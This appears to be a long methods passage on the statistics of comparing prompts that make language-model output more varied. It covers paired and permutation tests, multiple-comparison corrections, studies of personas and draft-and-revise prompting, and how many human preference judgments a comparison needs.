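Prompt B scores 0.03 higher than prompt A on average. If the two prompts had been tested on different tasks with this much variation, the standard error of the difference would be 0.068, and a difference of 0.03 could easily be due to chance. Because both prompts were tested on the same eight tasks, we can instead average the differences within each task, and that average has a standard error of only 0.007.

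The matching permutation test flips the sign of each task's difference at random. There are 2⁸ = 256 combinations of signs, and four of them give an average at least as far from zero as 0.03, so p = 4/256 = 0.016. With five tasks, the smallest possible p-value would be 2/32 = 0.06, so the test needs at least six tasks to get below 0.05.

*GENIE* (2026), which measures how much a story departs from other stories in features such as plot and setting, uses a similar design. It uses 50 writing prompts, with five stories per model and prompt, to compare methods for making models more creative. For most methods, it averages the scores for each prompt, pairs the averages and resamples the pairs. In a power analysis, power was at least 0.9 wherever 44 or more pairs remained after filtering. For one method, though, *GENIE* pairs individual stories. This treats stories from the same prompt as separate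 observations and probably overstates the significance of that method's gains.

*GENIE* also uses an *equivalence test*, which suits a claim that two sources are equally varied. The researcher decides in advance which differences are too small to matter, and calls the sources equivalent only if the 90% interval lies entirely within that range. For the pool of four vendors' models, the corrected 90% interval runs from about 0.030 below the students to 0.010 above. Calling the two equivalent would therefore require treating a loss of 0.03 as too small to matter, although it is larger than the gap between the students and GPT-4 Turbo.

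### Ranking many prompts

Meincke and colleagues ranked 35 prompts by the average similarity of their ideas. Bootstrap and permutation tests gave p-values below 0.01, and differences of about 0.01 between pools of 1,000 ideas were significant, which they say they expected with so many ideas. But the 1,000 ideas came from ten sessions, and if r was 0.05, the threshold for significance would rise from 0.01 to about 0.024. Of the other 34 prompts, 17 differ from the basic prompt by more than 0.01, but only six differ by more than 0.024.

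Testing many prompts also produces false positives. At the 5% level, comparing 34 useless prompts with a baseline yields 1.7 "significant" results on average, and comparing all 35 prompts with one another takes 595 tests and yields about 30. The simplest remedy is the *Bonferroni correction*, which divides the threshold by the number of tests. *GENIE* tests six features, so it requires p < 0.008. For 34 comparisons the threshold is 0.0015, which a permutation test can reach only with at least seven sessions per prompt. *Holm's method* gives the same protection and is never less powerful. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/34, the next with 0.05/33, and so on, and stops at the first p-value that exceeds its threshold.

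Correcting for multiple tests does not remove the bias in the highest-scoring prompt's score. If all 35 prompts were equally good and each average had a standard error of 0.006, the highest-scoring one would appear about 0.013 better than the typical prompt. A fair estimate of its advantage requires new sessions that were not used to choose it, ideally on new tasks.

Meincke and colleagues warn that some of their results may be noise because the sample for each prompt was limited, that significance is hard to interpret for cosine similarity, and that other kinds of ideas would probably produce a different ranking. Running more sessions with the same product brief would reduce the noise, but testing whether the ranking holds elsewhere requires other tasks.

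## Comparing prompts that ask for variety

When a model's options are too alike, the easiest thing to change is the prompt. People have tried polite requests, threats, famous personas and elaborate procedures, and these work in different ways:

| Instruction | Example | How it could help |
|---|---|---|
| Ask for variety or boldness | "No idea is the same" | Repeats become less likely after such a request |
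| Show earlier options and forbid repeats | "Make sure they are different from the previous ideas" | The context contains the options to avoid |
| Draft, then revise | Write short titles, make them more different, then describe them | Changes come before the model has written much about any option |
| Add a random persona or constraint | "a nursing student who works night shifts" | Each session starts from a different place |
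| Ask for probabilities | Five answers, each with its probability | The typical reply becomes a range of answers |

Revision and bans on repeats affect variety within a session. Random personas and constraints mainly make sessions differ from one another, so they suit a company that pools many sessions better than a person who reads one list.

### A ranking of 35 prompts

The ranking that Meincke and colleagues published in January 2024 was the first large comparison. Most prompts had ten sessions of 100 product ideas, nearly all on the March 2023 version of GPT-4 at temperature 0.7. Here are some of the results, with the students' own ideas for comparison:

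| Source or prompt | Mean similarity | Mean pairwise distance |
|---|---|---|
| Students | 0.243 | 0.757 |
| Draft and revise (newer GPT-4 version) | 0.255 | 0.745 |
| "Extremely creative entrepreneur" | 0.348 | 0.652 |
| "You are an AI" | 0.359 | 0.641 |
| "You are Steve Jobs" | 0.368 | 0.632 |
| Plea from a user who fears being fired | 0.370 | 0.630 |
| Promise of a $200 tip | 0.374 | 0.626 |
| Threat to turn the model off | 0.375 | 0.625 |
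| Plain prompt | 0.377 | 0.623 |
| "Most boring person alive" | 0.383 | 0.617 |
| Summary of a brainstorming article | 0.387 | 0.613 |
| Simulated team brainstorming | 0.393 | 0.607 |
| Five successful ideas as examples | 0.403 | 0.597 |
| The same five ideas with their similarity scores | 0.432 | 0.568 |

Apart from draft-and-revise, most of these differences are too small to interpret. Two prompts that are not in the table contain the same sentences in a different order, and their scores differ by 0.017. The Steve Jobs prompt scored only 0.009 above the plain prompt, and the prompt naming the most boring person alive scored only 0.006 below it. On the older GPT-4, only the extremely creative entrepreneur prompt exceeded the plain prompt by more than the corrected significance threshold of about 0.024. Even that result is uncertain, because adding "extremely creative" raised the distance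 by 0.058 in the basic entrepreneur prompt but changed it by between −0.014 and +0.014 in five longer versions.

The ranking includes three matched tests of a direct request for variety. Each compares a prompt with and without a sentence saying that it is extremely important for the ideas to be "diverse and bold". The prompts already ask for the most novel ideas ever seen, and cast the model as an entrepreneur, an extremely creative entrepreneur or Steve Jobs. With the added sentence, the distance fell in all three cases, by 0.022, 0.039 and 0.016. When the sentence asked for "good" ideas instead, the distance barely changed for the two entrepreneurs and fell by 0.010 for Steve Jobs. Three results in the same direction would occur by chance one time in four, so this is weak evidence that the request reduced variety, and no reason to think that the request helped.

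The prompt with similarity scores produced the least varied products. It listed five products, including a compact printer and a seat cushion, and gave the similarity of each pair. It did not include an instruction to aim for low similarity, so it does not test whether a model can use such feedback. Listing the same five products without the scores was enough to lower the distance by 0.026, probably because the model wrote more products like them.

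Team brainstorming scored below the plain prompt. In this method, 40 sessions produced 30 ideas each, and groups of four then combined their ideas and chose the best ten. Separate sessions tend to start with the same ideas, and ten groups choosing independently may well choose the same ones.

Selecting ideas after generation increased diversity far more than any of these prompts did. Meincke and colleagues used a program that started with one random idea and repeatedly added the idea that raised the average similarity least. The resulting 100 ideas had a mean pairwise distance of 0.856, well above the 0.757 for the students' ideas. The comparison is unfair to the students because nobody selected their ideas in this way. Selecting by a score also favors sets that score well because of flaws in the score. Still, anyone who can generate thousands of ideas should consider filtering them before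 refining the prompt's wording.

### How much does draft-and-revise help?

The draft-and-revise prompt, which this study and later ones call chain-of-thought prompting, asks the model to list 100 short titles, change them to make them "bolder and more different", and then write a description of each. The prompt's distance of 0.745 almost equalled the students' 0.757.

However, Meincke and colleagues ran this prompt on a November 2023 preview of GPT-4 Turbo, because the older GPT-4's context window was too small. The difference of 0.122 from the plain prompt therefore combines the effects of the instruction and the newer model. Their appendix describes two checks but gives no scores for either. In the first, they ran the prompts on the older GPT-4 with only 30 ideas per session. In the second, they ran both the plain and the draft-and-revise prompts on the newer version.

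Later data suggest that the model contributed substantially. Terwiesch and colleagues gave the April 2024 version of GPT-4 Turbo a plain prompt, and it reached 0.756 without any revision. The two studies used the same task and embedding model but differed in temperature and in how they collected ideas, so the match is only approximate.

The clearest evidence from a single model comes from the long sessions, where the draft-and-revise instruction reduced repeats by about two percentage points. Its advantage was largest between the 100th and the 500th idea. The instruction evidently had an effect, but a much smaller one than the ranking suggests.

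Meincke and colleagues also dropped about 15% of the draft-and-revise runs, because the model had classed its first titles as bold enough and left them unchanged. Someone using the prompt would get those runs too. If they were as repetitive as runs of the plain prompt on the older GPT-4, including them would lower the distance from 0.745 to about 0.727. Dropping them therefore probably explains less of the gain than the change of model does.

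In the later study, draft-and-revise raised the distance for GPT-4o from 0.679 to 0.698. This gain of 0.019 is smaller than the corrected margin of about 0.025, so it could be chance. The gain over the original GPT-4, which had scored 0.585, is 0.113, but 0.094 of that comes from the change to GPT-4o. Terwiesch and colleagues use this comparison with the original GPT-4 when they write that the method meaningfully increased diversity.

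The small effect has at least two possible explanations. GPT-4o revised its ideas in batches of ten because it did not always follow all the steps for larger sets, so each revision compared only a few ideas. The plain prompt also produced lists of 100, a length that already requires a model to go beyond its most obvious answers and leaves less for a revision to improve.

### Random personas and constraints

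Terwiesch and colleagues tested several other ways to increase variety in the same GPT-4o experiment. For the persona prompt, they gave each of the 20 sessions a different student persona, such as an aerospace engineering student in a rocketry club. The constraint prompt worked the same way, but with requirements such as "must fold flat to fit in an envelope".

| Method | Mean pairwise distance |
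|---|---|
| Students | 0.773 |
| Random personas | 0.757 |
| New solutions to problems that students had chosen | 0.739 |
| Random constraints | 0.735 |
| Draft and revise | 0.698 |
| Random Shakespeare sonnet before the request | 0.686 |
| Plain prompt | 0.679 |
| Make each idea bolder, twice | 0.575 |

Personas and constraints probably increase variety because they change which answer is most likely. A night-shift nurse has different needs from a rocket builder, and a product that folds flat cannot be a desk organizer. Adding unrelated text before the request is evidently not enough, since a sonnet produced a gain of only 0.007, well within the margin of error.

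For the third method in the table, GPT-4o received 100 student ideas and proposed new products that solved the same problems. The variety of its products therefore comes partly from the students, whose ideas gave it up to 100 different starting points. Prompting with personas did at least as well without any human ideas.

A persona helps a pool of sessions only if it varies. Meincke and colleagues used Steve Jobs in all ten sessions, so every session shifted in the same direction and the ideas remained about as similar as before. Terwiesch and colleagues tested this point directly with five sets of personas and five sets of constraints, from ordinary to bizarre. The table shows how far each set fell short of the students:

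| Personas | Shortfall | Constraints | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly identical business students | 0.088 | Mild (more than one colour) | 0.053 |
| Wealthy professionals | 0.048 | Practical (stackable) | 0.082 |
| Varied students | 0.029 | Demanding (edible or food-safe) | 0.044 |
| Unusual people (a falconer) | 0.037 | Extreme (fits inside a walnut shell) | 0.018 |
| Outlandish characters (a sentient cloud) | 0.055 | Impossible (runs on happiness) | 0.040 |

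The plain prompt fell short by about 0.10, so nearly identical personas barely improved on it. Personas stranger than the varied students brought no further improvement. Their ideas were further from the students' ideas but still clustered together. The constraints show no clear pattern, and it is hard to see why requiring a product to come in two colours should lead to more variety than requiring it to stack. Each set is a small sample of the constraints someone could have written, and another set of "practical" constraints might have scored quite differently. Even for the same varied students, the shortfall is 0.029 here but 0.016 in the main comparison, presumably because the two analyses used different samples of ideas.

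Random personas can also reduce variety. In the contest data on recycling and reuse that Terwiesch and colleagues reanalysed, GPT-4 wrote problems and solutions with no persona, a random one or an expert one. The random personas lowered the mean pairwise distance in all four comparisons, by 0.058 to 0.095, while the expert personas changed it by at most 0.022. Each set had only 30 entries, but four drops of this size are hard to dismiss. The two experiments differ in model, topic and persona wording, so the cause is unclear, and personas are worth testing on the intended task before use.

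### Why bolder ideas can be more alike

Repeatedly asking for bolder ideas produced the least variety of any of these prompts. GPT-4o revised 100 ideas to make each one bolder, then revised the results in the same way. The distance fell to 0.575, compared with 0.679 for the plain prompt. Terwiesch and colleagues noticed that many of the revised products had gained similar features, particularly scents.

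Asking a model to make ideas "bolder" pushes them all in the same direction. If GPT-4o's most probable way to make a product bolder is to add a scent, then a lamp, a pillow and a notebook may all end up scented. Asking it to make ideas more different from *each other* doesn't push them in a shared direction, but this can work only if the model has the whole list in its context. The draft-and-revise prompt asks for both, so some of its revisions may cancel each other out. Nobody has compared the two requests separately in this setting, although the test would be easy to run.

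### Showing earlier options

A model can imitate the earlier options in its prompt or avoid them. The five successful products made GPT-4's ideas more alike because the prompt presented them as good examples. A list of options to avoid should make the ideas more varied.

In one condition of the contest data, a person asked GPT-4 for an answer and then kept asking for a different one in the same conversation. In the other, every answer came from an independent attempt. According to Terwiesch and colleagues, the single conversation gave a larger mean pairwise distance in all six comparisons, by 0.034 to 0.120. As with lists and separate sessions, the two conditions also differ in whether the model can see its earlier answers, so the result doesn't show how much the request for a different answer adds when those answers are already visible.

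The results of Ibrahim and colleagues in *Anchorless Diversification* suggest that showing the model a few earlier answers to avoid works better for reducing near-duplicates, while having it name broad directions first works better for covering more ground.

### Asking for answers with probabilities

Verbalized sampling asks a model for several answers with the probability of each, so "Tell me a joke about coffee" becomes a request for five jokes about coffee with their probabilities. Zhang, Yu and colleagues proposed the method in 2025 to counter the preference for familiar text. If training has made one joke the typical reply to a request for a single joke, the model will keep repeating it. The typical reply to a request for five is a set of jokes with different probabilities, which can include less familiar ones. The prompt can also ask only for answers with a low probability, such as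 below 10%.

The method can work even if the stated probabilities are inaccurate. In creative writing, it increased diversity to between 1.6 and 2.1 times that of a direct request, and more capable models benefited more. But the method also asks for a list, and lists are more varied than separate answers even without probabilities. Measuring the effect of the probabilities therefore requires comparing the method with a request for five jokes that gives the same instructions but doesn't ask for probabilities.

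### Combining personas with revision

Deng and colleagues tested personas and draft-and-revise separately and together, again with 99 sessions of ten fitness products per condition. In one condition, every session had a different "ordinary" persona, such as a retired accountant, a hobbyist radio DJ or a museum curator, drawn at random from a public collection of more than 200,000. Another used 99 well-known people, mostly founders and executives of fitness companies. The table shows how many combinations of context, need and form each condition produced. The last two columns, for GPT-5.6 Sol only, show how many categories ten first ideas covered and how many new categories each further idea added within a session.

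| Condition | GPT-4o | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.6 Sol | Categories in ten first ideas (Sol) | New categories per further idea (Sol) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 89 | 63 | 68 | 4.2 | 0.99 |
| Draft and revise | 162 | 135 | 144 | 8.3 | 1.41 |
| Creative personas | 164 | 196 | 172 | 13.0 | 0.82 |
| Ordinary personas | 208 | 215 | 198 | 13.1 | 0.82 |
| Ordinary personas, draft and revise | 264 | 274 | 263 | 15.1 | 1.22 |
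| People, plain prompt | 208 | 208 | 208 | 14.3 | 1.02 |

Personas made the first ideas more varied across sessions but made the ideas within each session less varied. A model that writes as a radio DJ keeps returning to the DJ's interests, so later ideas add fewer new categories than with the plain prompt. A persona would probably make the list less varied for someone who wants just one from GPT-5.6 Sol. Revision had its clearest effect on variety within a session. It also made first ideas more varied on GPT-5.6 Sol, but on Gemini 3.1 Pro it made them more alike, with 7.1 categories instead of 9.1.

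The gains from the two methods almost add up. For GPT-4o, revision alone added 73 combinations and ordinary personas alone added 119. If these gains added up fully, using both methods would give 281 combinations, and the actual number was 264. For the other two models, the sums are 4 to 5% too high. A small shortfall is expected because new combinations become harder to find as a set grows. These results support the claim by Deng and colleagues that the two methods address separate problems, and they make using both the best-supported choice for a large pool.

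Deng and colleagues also gave a version of the revision task to 83 people, who each wrote ten short summaries of ideas and then revised them to be more distinct. With 830 ideas per group, these people covered 184 combinations, people not asked to revise covered 196, and GPT-4o with personas and revision covered 240. Revision did not increase the variety of people's ideas, so the human baseline was not unfairly disadvantaged by lacking it.

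The effect of revision itself is uncertain because the plain sessions produced full ideas one at a time, while the draft-and-revise sessions produced all ten together, starting with short titles. Deng and colleagues ran a further test in which GPT-4o wrote ten full ideas one at a time and then revised them. In sets of 830 ideas, this raised the number of combinations from 85 to 103, compared with 152 for the original draft-and-revise procedure. With personas, the number rose from 190 to 203, compared with 240. Revising finished ideas thus accounts for only about a quarter of the gain. The rest could come from writing all ten ideas together, from starting with short titles, or from titles being easier to change than finished ideas. A condition with ten short titles and no revision would help to separate these explanations.

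The advantage of ordinary personas over creative ones is also uncertain. Nearly all the creative personas work in fitness, while the ordinary ones come from many backgrounds, so the comparison does not show that a famous innovator is a worse persona than an unknown accountant. On GPT-5.6 Sol the gap was 26 combinations, and a permutation test on whole sessions gave p = 0.07. The two kinds of persona were nearly equal for first ideas on both newer models.

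### Creativity methods as prompts

Consultants and designers have developed many methods to help people get past their first ideas. *IDEAFix* (Carichon, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) turned six of them into prompts, including brainstorming, design thinking and TRIZ, which Soviet engineers developed for technical problems. It added four strategies designed for language models and two control prompts, for a total of 25 prompts. One of the four strategies has the model sort its first ideas into categories and then look for ideas outside them.

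Carichon and colleagues used much more varied tasks than a single product brief. They wrote 81 briefs, from an irrigation system to a political campaign, and added adjectives to create six further versions of each. Five models from 2024 and 2025 answered every combination three times, with about 14,000 requests per model and run. The study concludes that simple prompts can make solutions more original, but that different models still produce similar output.

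Two features of the design complicate comparisons between its prompts. One control prompt already asks for "as many diverse and creative solutions as possible", so the other prompts face the demanding test of improving on an ordinary request for variety. The novelty measure instead puts the control prompts at a disadvantage, because it is the distance from the ideas they produced for the plain brief.

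The prompts also don't specify how many ideas to give. Averaged over all prompts, Grok 4.1 Fast gave 20.2 ideas per list, with a mean pairwise distance of 0.482, and Gemini 2.5 Flash gave 10.4, with a distance of 0.464. Qwen3 gave almost as many ideas as Grok but had the lowest distance of the five models, 0.403, so longer lists are not always more varied. If list length also differs between prompts, a prompt may appear more varied only because it led to longer lists, with more unusual ideas near the end.

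### The cost in quality and relevance

A prompt can raise a diversity score by making the options worse. Meincke and colleagues give a pill that makes students healthy, good-looking and smart as an example of a useless idea. They also found in early tests that ideas became less relevant in long sessions unless the prompt kept repeating who the product was for.

There is little evidence on how prompting for variety affects the quality of ideas. Terwiesch and colleagues measured customers' interest only in ideas from the plain prompt and from a prompt that included six successful ideas, both on the original GPT-4. Including the examples raised average purchase interest from 46.4% to 49.3% and slightly lowered the mean pairwise distance between ideas. Both differences could be due to chance, though they fit the expected trade-off between quality and variety. The study did not ask customers about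 ideas from prompts that used personas, constraints or draft-and-revise, and Deng and colleagues leave the effect on quality and usefulness to future work.

In the data of Terwiesch and colleagues, purchase interest in a student's idea was 2.9 percentage points lower for every additional 0.1 of distance from the closest GPT-4 idea. This is indirect evidence that a prompt that pushes a model away from its usual answers might also lower purchase interest. However, novelty had almost no correlation with purchase interest (−0.08), so unusual ideas are not necessarily unpopular.

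A prompt that adds variety can improve the best option in a list even if it lowers average quality slightly. Suppose it raises the number of different options in a list of ten from six to eight. If quality follows a bell curve, the best of six options is on average 1.27 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of eight is 1.42. The prompt therefore improves the best option only if it lowers average quality by less than about 0.16 standard deviations. This limit is higher if the prompt also increases the spread in quality, and lower for someone who reads only the first two or three options.

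To test for a loss of quality, a researcher can mix the options from both prompts, hide their source, and have raters judge whether each option answers the original request and how good it is. The raters should not see any added persona or constraint, because they might credit an option for satisfying it. For example, an edible phone stand satisfies the constraint "edible", but the student who asked for product ideas did not ask for edible ones. The researcher can then count distinct options only among those the raters judge usable, which can change which prompt gives more variety. Suppose a plain prompt gives seven distinct options out of ten, all usable, and a prompt with impossible constraints gives nine, of which only five are usable.

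Automatic checks of relevance are weaker than human judgement. Carichon and colleagues measure how often words from the brief reappear in the output. This would catch an answer about a different subject, but it would also penalise a good solution that used different words. The measure can screen large numbers of options before people judge a sample.

### A protocol for a fair comparison

Most of the doubts about these results come from things that changed along with the instruction. The following protocol holds them fixed:

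1. **Decide what should become more varied.** For a user who reads one list, score each list separately. For a company that merges sessions, score pools of equal size. A persona prompt can win on pools and lose on lists.
2. **Use one exact model version.** Keep the temperature and reasoning setting the same, and alternate between prompts so that a silent update affects both. If a prompt runs only on a newer model, run the plain prompt there too and publish both scores.
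3. **Match the procedure.** Request the same number of options in the same number of steps. Draft-and-revise needs a control that writes titles and descriptions without revising them, and a request for five answers with probabilities needs one for five answers without them.
4. **Fix the length and format of the options.** Ask for one sentence of about 20 words, remove titles and any mention of the persona before scoring, and report the average word count for each prompt.
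5. **Keep every run.** Medical trials count patients who stop taking a drug in their original group, and the same rule works here. If the model skips the revision, score the list it gives. If it gives no usable list, record a failure, and show how the result would change if the missing runs had been as repetitive as the plain prompt's.
6. **Vary the wording.** Write three or more versions of each instruction, since the order of the sentences alone moved one score by 0.017. For personas and constraints, draw several random sets. A result from 20 personas says little about personas in general if most of the gain comes from three of them.
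7. **Test every prompt on the same tasks.** Include tasks of the kind that users bring, and compare the prompts within each task.
8. **Choose the scores and the acceptable loss of quality in advance.** Then confirm the winning prompt on new sessions and tasks.

For example, a researcher might compare four conditions: a plain prompt, random personas, revision, and random personas with revision. With 20 tasks, five sessions per task and ten options per session, each condition would have 100 sessions, making 400 sessions and 4,000 options in total. Embeddings can score all the options with little compute. People could judge only a small sample, which the researcher should choose at random before looking at the embedding scores.

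## How many human judgments a comparison needs

Judging sets of options for variety takes people longer than judging single options. A rater who compares two lists of ten for variety has to read all twenty options and keep them in mind to give one verdict, whereas scoring ten options for quality gives ten ratings. If the options average 20 words, each verdict requires reading 400 words, which takes roughly two minutes.

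Checking every pair for duplicates is slower still, because a set of 20 options has 190 pairs. In *JUDGEBERT* (Beauchemin, Albert-Rochette and colleagues, 2025), five law students judged whether 297 simplified sentences from insurance forms kept the legal meaning of the originals. The students could spend up to five minutes on each pair, and each took up to 30 hours in total. They still agreed only weakly about legal meaning, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.10, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. Everyday advice is easier to compare than insurance clauses, but even at 20 seconds per pair, one rater would need over an hour for one set of 20.

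Judging a whole set at once takes less work than rating every pair in it, and Tevet and Berant found that it also works better. A study therefore usually has to plan how many whole-set judgments to collect.

### The sample size for a preference test

In a preference test, each judgment is a vote for one of two sides, such as the lists from prompts A and B. If B wins a share p of the judgments, the *preference margin* is d = p − 0.5. A win rate of 60% is a margin of 0.10.

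The required number of judgments, n, follows from the standard error of the observed win rate, which is about 0.5/√n when p is near one half. For a result to be significant at the 5% level, the observed win rate must be at least 1.96 standard errors away from 50%. The observed rate also varies around the true one, and 90% of the time it is no more than 1.28 standard errors below it. For 90% power, the true win rate must therefore be 1.96 + 1.28 = 3.24 standard errors above 50%:

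d = 3.24 × 0.5/√n, so n = 2.63/d²

For 80% power, 0.84 replaces 1.28, and the formula becomes n = 1.96/d².

| True win rate | Margin | Judgments for 80% power | Judgments for 90% power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.30 | 22 | 29 |
| 70% | 0.20 | 49 | 66 |
| 65% | 0.15 | 87 | 117 |
| 60% | 0.10 | 196 | 263 |
| 56% | 0.06 | 544 | 731 |
| 55% | 0.05 | 784 | about 1,050 |
| 52% | 0.02 | 4,900 | about 6,600 |

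Halving the margin above a 50% win rate quadruples the number of judgments needed. If each judgment takes two minutes, detecting a 60% win rate takes about nine hours of rating, and detecting a 55% win rate takes 35 hours. These are minimums because the formula assumes that judgments are independent and that raters never declare a tie.

### What a study with 20 tasks can detect

Suppose a researcher compares two prompts on 20 tasks, with one verdict per task, and prompt B's true win rate is 65%. The usual test is the *sign test*, which calculates how often 20 tosses of a fair coin would give a result at least as lopsided as the one observed. At least 14 heads or at least 14 tails come up 11.5% of the time, so 14 wins would not be significant at the usual 5% level. At least 15 of either come up 4.1% of the time, so prompt B needs at least 15 wins to show a significant difference.

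If prompt B's true win rate is 65%, it gets 15 or more wins in only 25% of such studies. In the studies where it does, its average win rate is 79%, which makes its margin over 50% look almost twice as large as it is.

The same calculation for other true win rates gives:

| True win rate | Chance that B wins significantly | Average win rate reported in those cases |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 6% | 77% |
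| 60% | 13% | 78% |
| 65% | 25% | 79% |
| 70% | 42% | 80% |
| 80% | 80% | 83% |

The reported win rate is nearly the same in every row, so a significant result from 20 tasks is a poor guide to the size of the difference. When the true win rate is 55%, prompt A, the worse prompt, wins significantly in 0.6% of studies, which is about one in ten of the significant results.

Exaggerated results also lead researchers to make the next study too small. Someone who believes the win rate is 79% would calculate that 31 judgments are enough to confirm it. If the true rate is 65%, a study of that size has only about a one-in-three chance of succeeding, and its failure might look like evidence that the first result was false.

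### How common small studies are

*With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (Card, Henderson and colleagues, 2020) is the first broad survey of statistical power in language research. Its data on human ratings come from 117 comparisons in 41 papers at EMNLP 2019, a major conference in the field. In each, raters used a scale to compare a new model with the best earlier one. 69% of the comparisons used 100 items or fewer, and only 18% used more than 200. The most common number of ratings per item was three, but the number was not reported for about a third of the comparisons, so their power cannot be calculated.

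Rating studies have more sources of variation than a simple vote, since some items are better than others and some raters are more generous. Card and colleagues therefore estimated power by simulation:

1. Assume a true difference between the models, and realistic amounts of variation between items and between raters.
2. Generate an artificial data set with the planned numbers of items and raters.
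3. Run the planned significance test on it.
4. Repeat this many times and count how often the test finds a significant difference in the right direction.

The amounts of variation came from several large data sets of human ratings. With the variation typical of these data sets, a study with three raters and 100 items had less than 80% power unless the true difference was at least 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is almost a full point on a five-point scale. Even with low variation, detecting a difference of 0.05 took ten or more raters for 100 items.

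If journals and conferences mainly published significant results, small studies should report larger differences than big ones. Card and colleagues found a slight tendency in this direction, but it could easily be due to chance (p = 0.32). Their survey shows that many studies were too small to detect modest differences, but it doesn't show how many published differences were exaggerated.

The problem looked worse when Howcroft and Rieser (2021), in *What happens if you treat ordinal ratings as interval data?*, repeated the simulations with more realistic assumptions. Each rater saw only 25 items, and the ratings were *ordinal*, meaning that the step from 1 to 2 on the scale need not be as large as the step from 4 to 5. Most researchers analyse ratings as if all steps were equal. An analysis that estimates the size of each step had higher power in every setting, and with 50 items it did about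 as well as the usual analysis with 100. But even this analysis had only just adequate power to detect typical differences with 100 items and three ratings per item.

*Searching for a higher power in the human evaluation of MT* (Wei, Kocmi and Federmann, 2022) likewise found that typical budgets for human judgments of machine translation are often too small to compare two systems reliably.

The findings on rating scales apply to studies that ask people to rate the diversity of a set from 1 to 5, but none of these papers examined diversity ratings. Those ratings may vary more than ratings of fluency or quality because raters disagree about which differences matter.

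### How large preference margins are in practice

The table of sample sizes is useful only to someone who knows roughly what margin to expect. The independent researcher Wilson Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, looked up the margins in existing collections of votes. The main one is Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors type a request, see answers from two unnamed models, and vote for the better one. Lee analysed the 34 pairs of models that had at least 200 votes, not counting ties. He also analysed 15 pairs from MT-Bench, a fixed set of prompts for which people compared models' answers.

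The formula gives these sample sizes for the margins that Lee reports:

| Margin | Chatbot Arena | Judgments needed | MT-Bench | Judgments needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median pair | 0.321 | 26 | 0.285 | 32 |
| 25th percentile | 0.190 | 73 | 0.187 | 75 |
| 10th percentile | 0.082 | 391 | 0.047 | 1,191 |

Most pairs were therefore easy to tell apart. Only 6 of the 34 Arena pairs (18%) and 3 of the 15 MT-Bench pairs (20%) had a margin of 0.10 or less. This conflicts with the paper's abstract, which says that most comparisons have small margins and need far more judgments than researchers usually collect. The paper also states that margins of up to 0.10 require at least 500 judgments, but a margin of exactly 0.10 requires 263. About 500 are needed for a margin of 0.072, the median of those six Arena pairs.

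Lee found small margins in other kinds of data too. The margin was 0.10 or less in 14% of comparisons of AI-generated images and 41% of comparisons of computer programs that people could run before voting. Among these small-margin comparisons, the median margin was 0.045 for images and 0.049 for programs, which by the formula require about 1,300 and 1,100 judgments. Lee reports roughly 1,600 and 1,364, which are close to what 95% power would require. The percentages of small margins are also rough, because some image and code comparisons have as few as ten votes. With ten votes, two equally good models would show a margin above 0.10 about a third of the time.

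The easy pairs in the Arena are a poor guide to comparisons of prompts. Two models can differ in knowledge, style and length, and Lee notes that pairs with a clear winner tend to attract more votes. Outputs from two prompts for the same model often differ much less. A comparison of a plain prompt with a slightly reworded one will probably show a margin in the lower part of the table, or below it.

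Ties increase the number of votes a comparison needs. In the typical Arena pair, 11% of votes were ties, but the share rose to 21% among pairs with a margin of 0.10 or less. At the higher rate, a researcher who needs 263 decisive votes has to collect about 333. Counting each tie as half a vote for each side does not help, because it pulls the win rate towards 50%.

### Why moving judgments around rarely helps

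Lee examined when a researcher with too few judgments can compensate by concentrating them on the tasks where the two prompts differ most. The information in one judgment grows roughly with the square of the margin, which is also why the formula contains d². If prompt B has a margin of 0.10 on every type of task, a judgment gives the same information on each, so no way of dividing 150 judgments among them can give as much information as 263.

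A comparison can need fewer judgments if the whole difference lies in a few types of task. Suppose there are ten equally common types, and prompt B has a margin of 0.30 on two of them and none on the other eight. The average margin is 0.06, so a study that covers all types equally needs 731 judgments. A study of only the two relevant types needs 29, but the researcher first has to find them. Lee suggests collecting at least 10 × log(number of types) judgments on each type for this. For ten types, that is 24 judgments each, so the two stages together take about 270.

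This saves judgments, but the second stage tests a narrower claim. It can show that prompt B is better for, say, product names and gift ideas, but the win rate over all ten types is still only 56%. The researcher must also leave the first-stage judgments out of the final test, because those two types were chosen for B's good results in that stage.

When nobody knows where the difference lies, giving each type its proportional share is the safest plan. Lee proves that no other plan does substantially better in the worst case. If a plan gives one type less than its share, the difference may lie in that type.

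Lee then replayed both strategies on the existing votes. In the Arena data, the two-stage method did not raise power on average and sometimes lowered it. The Arena data was not ideal for this test because almost every prompt appears only once per pair of models, so Lee had to group prompts into coarse types such as languages. In MT-Bench, average power rose from 6.7% to 8.1%, with most of the gain in a few pairs. Both figures are very low, since a test would come out significant about 5% of the time even if there were no real difference.

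Choosing different tasks can help detect differences between models more than dividing judgments differently, but the evidence is mixed. For pairs of models that appeared in both collections, win rates varied about 1.5 times as much between prompts in the Arena as in MT-Bench. Lee concludes that carefully selected prompts make margins larger and differences easier to detect. In samples of 50 votes per pair, differences did stand out more clearly in MT-Bench, but the median and smallest margins in the table above are lower for MT-Bench than for the Arena. Selecting tasks also limits the conclusion to tasks of that kind.

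### What a pilot can and cannot tell

Lee advises running a pilot with 30 to 100 decisive judgments to estimate the margin used in the formula. In the paper's example, a pilot of 50 judgments gives a win rate of 56%, which implies a main study of 731 judgments. If the pilot's margin is 0.05 or less, the researcher should expect to need about a thousand judgments and consider either using a more focused set of tasks or reporting the comparison as underpowered.

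A pilot of 50 judgments can't measure a small margin precisely enough to set the size of the main study. With 28 wins out of 50, the 95% interval for the true win rate runs from about 42% to 70%. The main study needs 66 judgments if the true rate is 70% and 731 if it is the observed 56%, and if the true rate is below 50%, the other prompt is better. If the true rate is 60%, a pilot of 50 will show a margin of 0.05 or less more than one time in five. A researcher who stops there will miss a difference that a study of 263 judgments could have confirmed.

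The pilot is more useful for spotting large differences. If 40 of 50 judgments favour prompt B, the difference is already clear, and the remaining effort can go into testing more kinds of task. A pilot also shows how long a judgment takes, how often raters see a tie, and whether they understand the question.

It is better to base the sample size on the win rate that would matter in practice. If a prompt that wins 55% of the time isn't worth adopting, but one that wins 60% of the time is, the study needs 263 judgments, whatever the pilot's result. Card and colleagues recommend calculating power for a range of possible differences, and advise against calculating it afterwards from the observed difference.

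### More raters or more tasks

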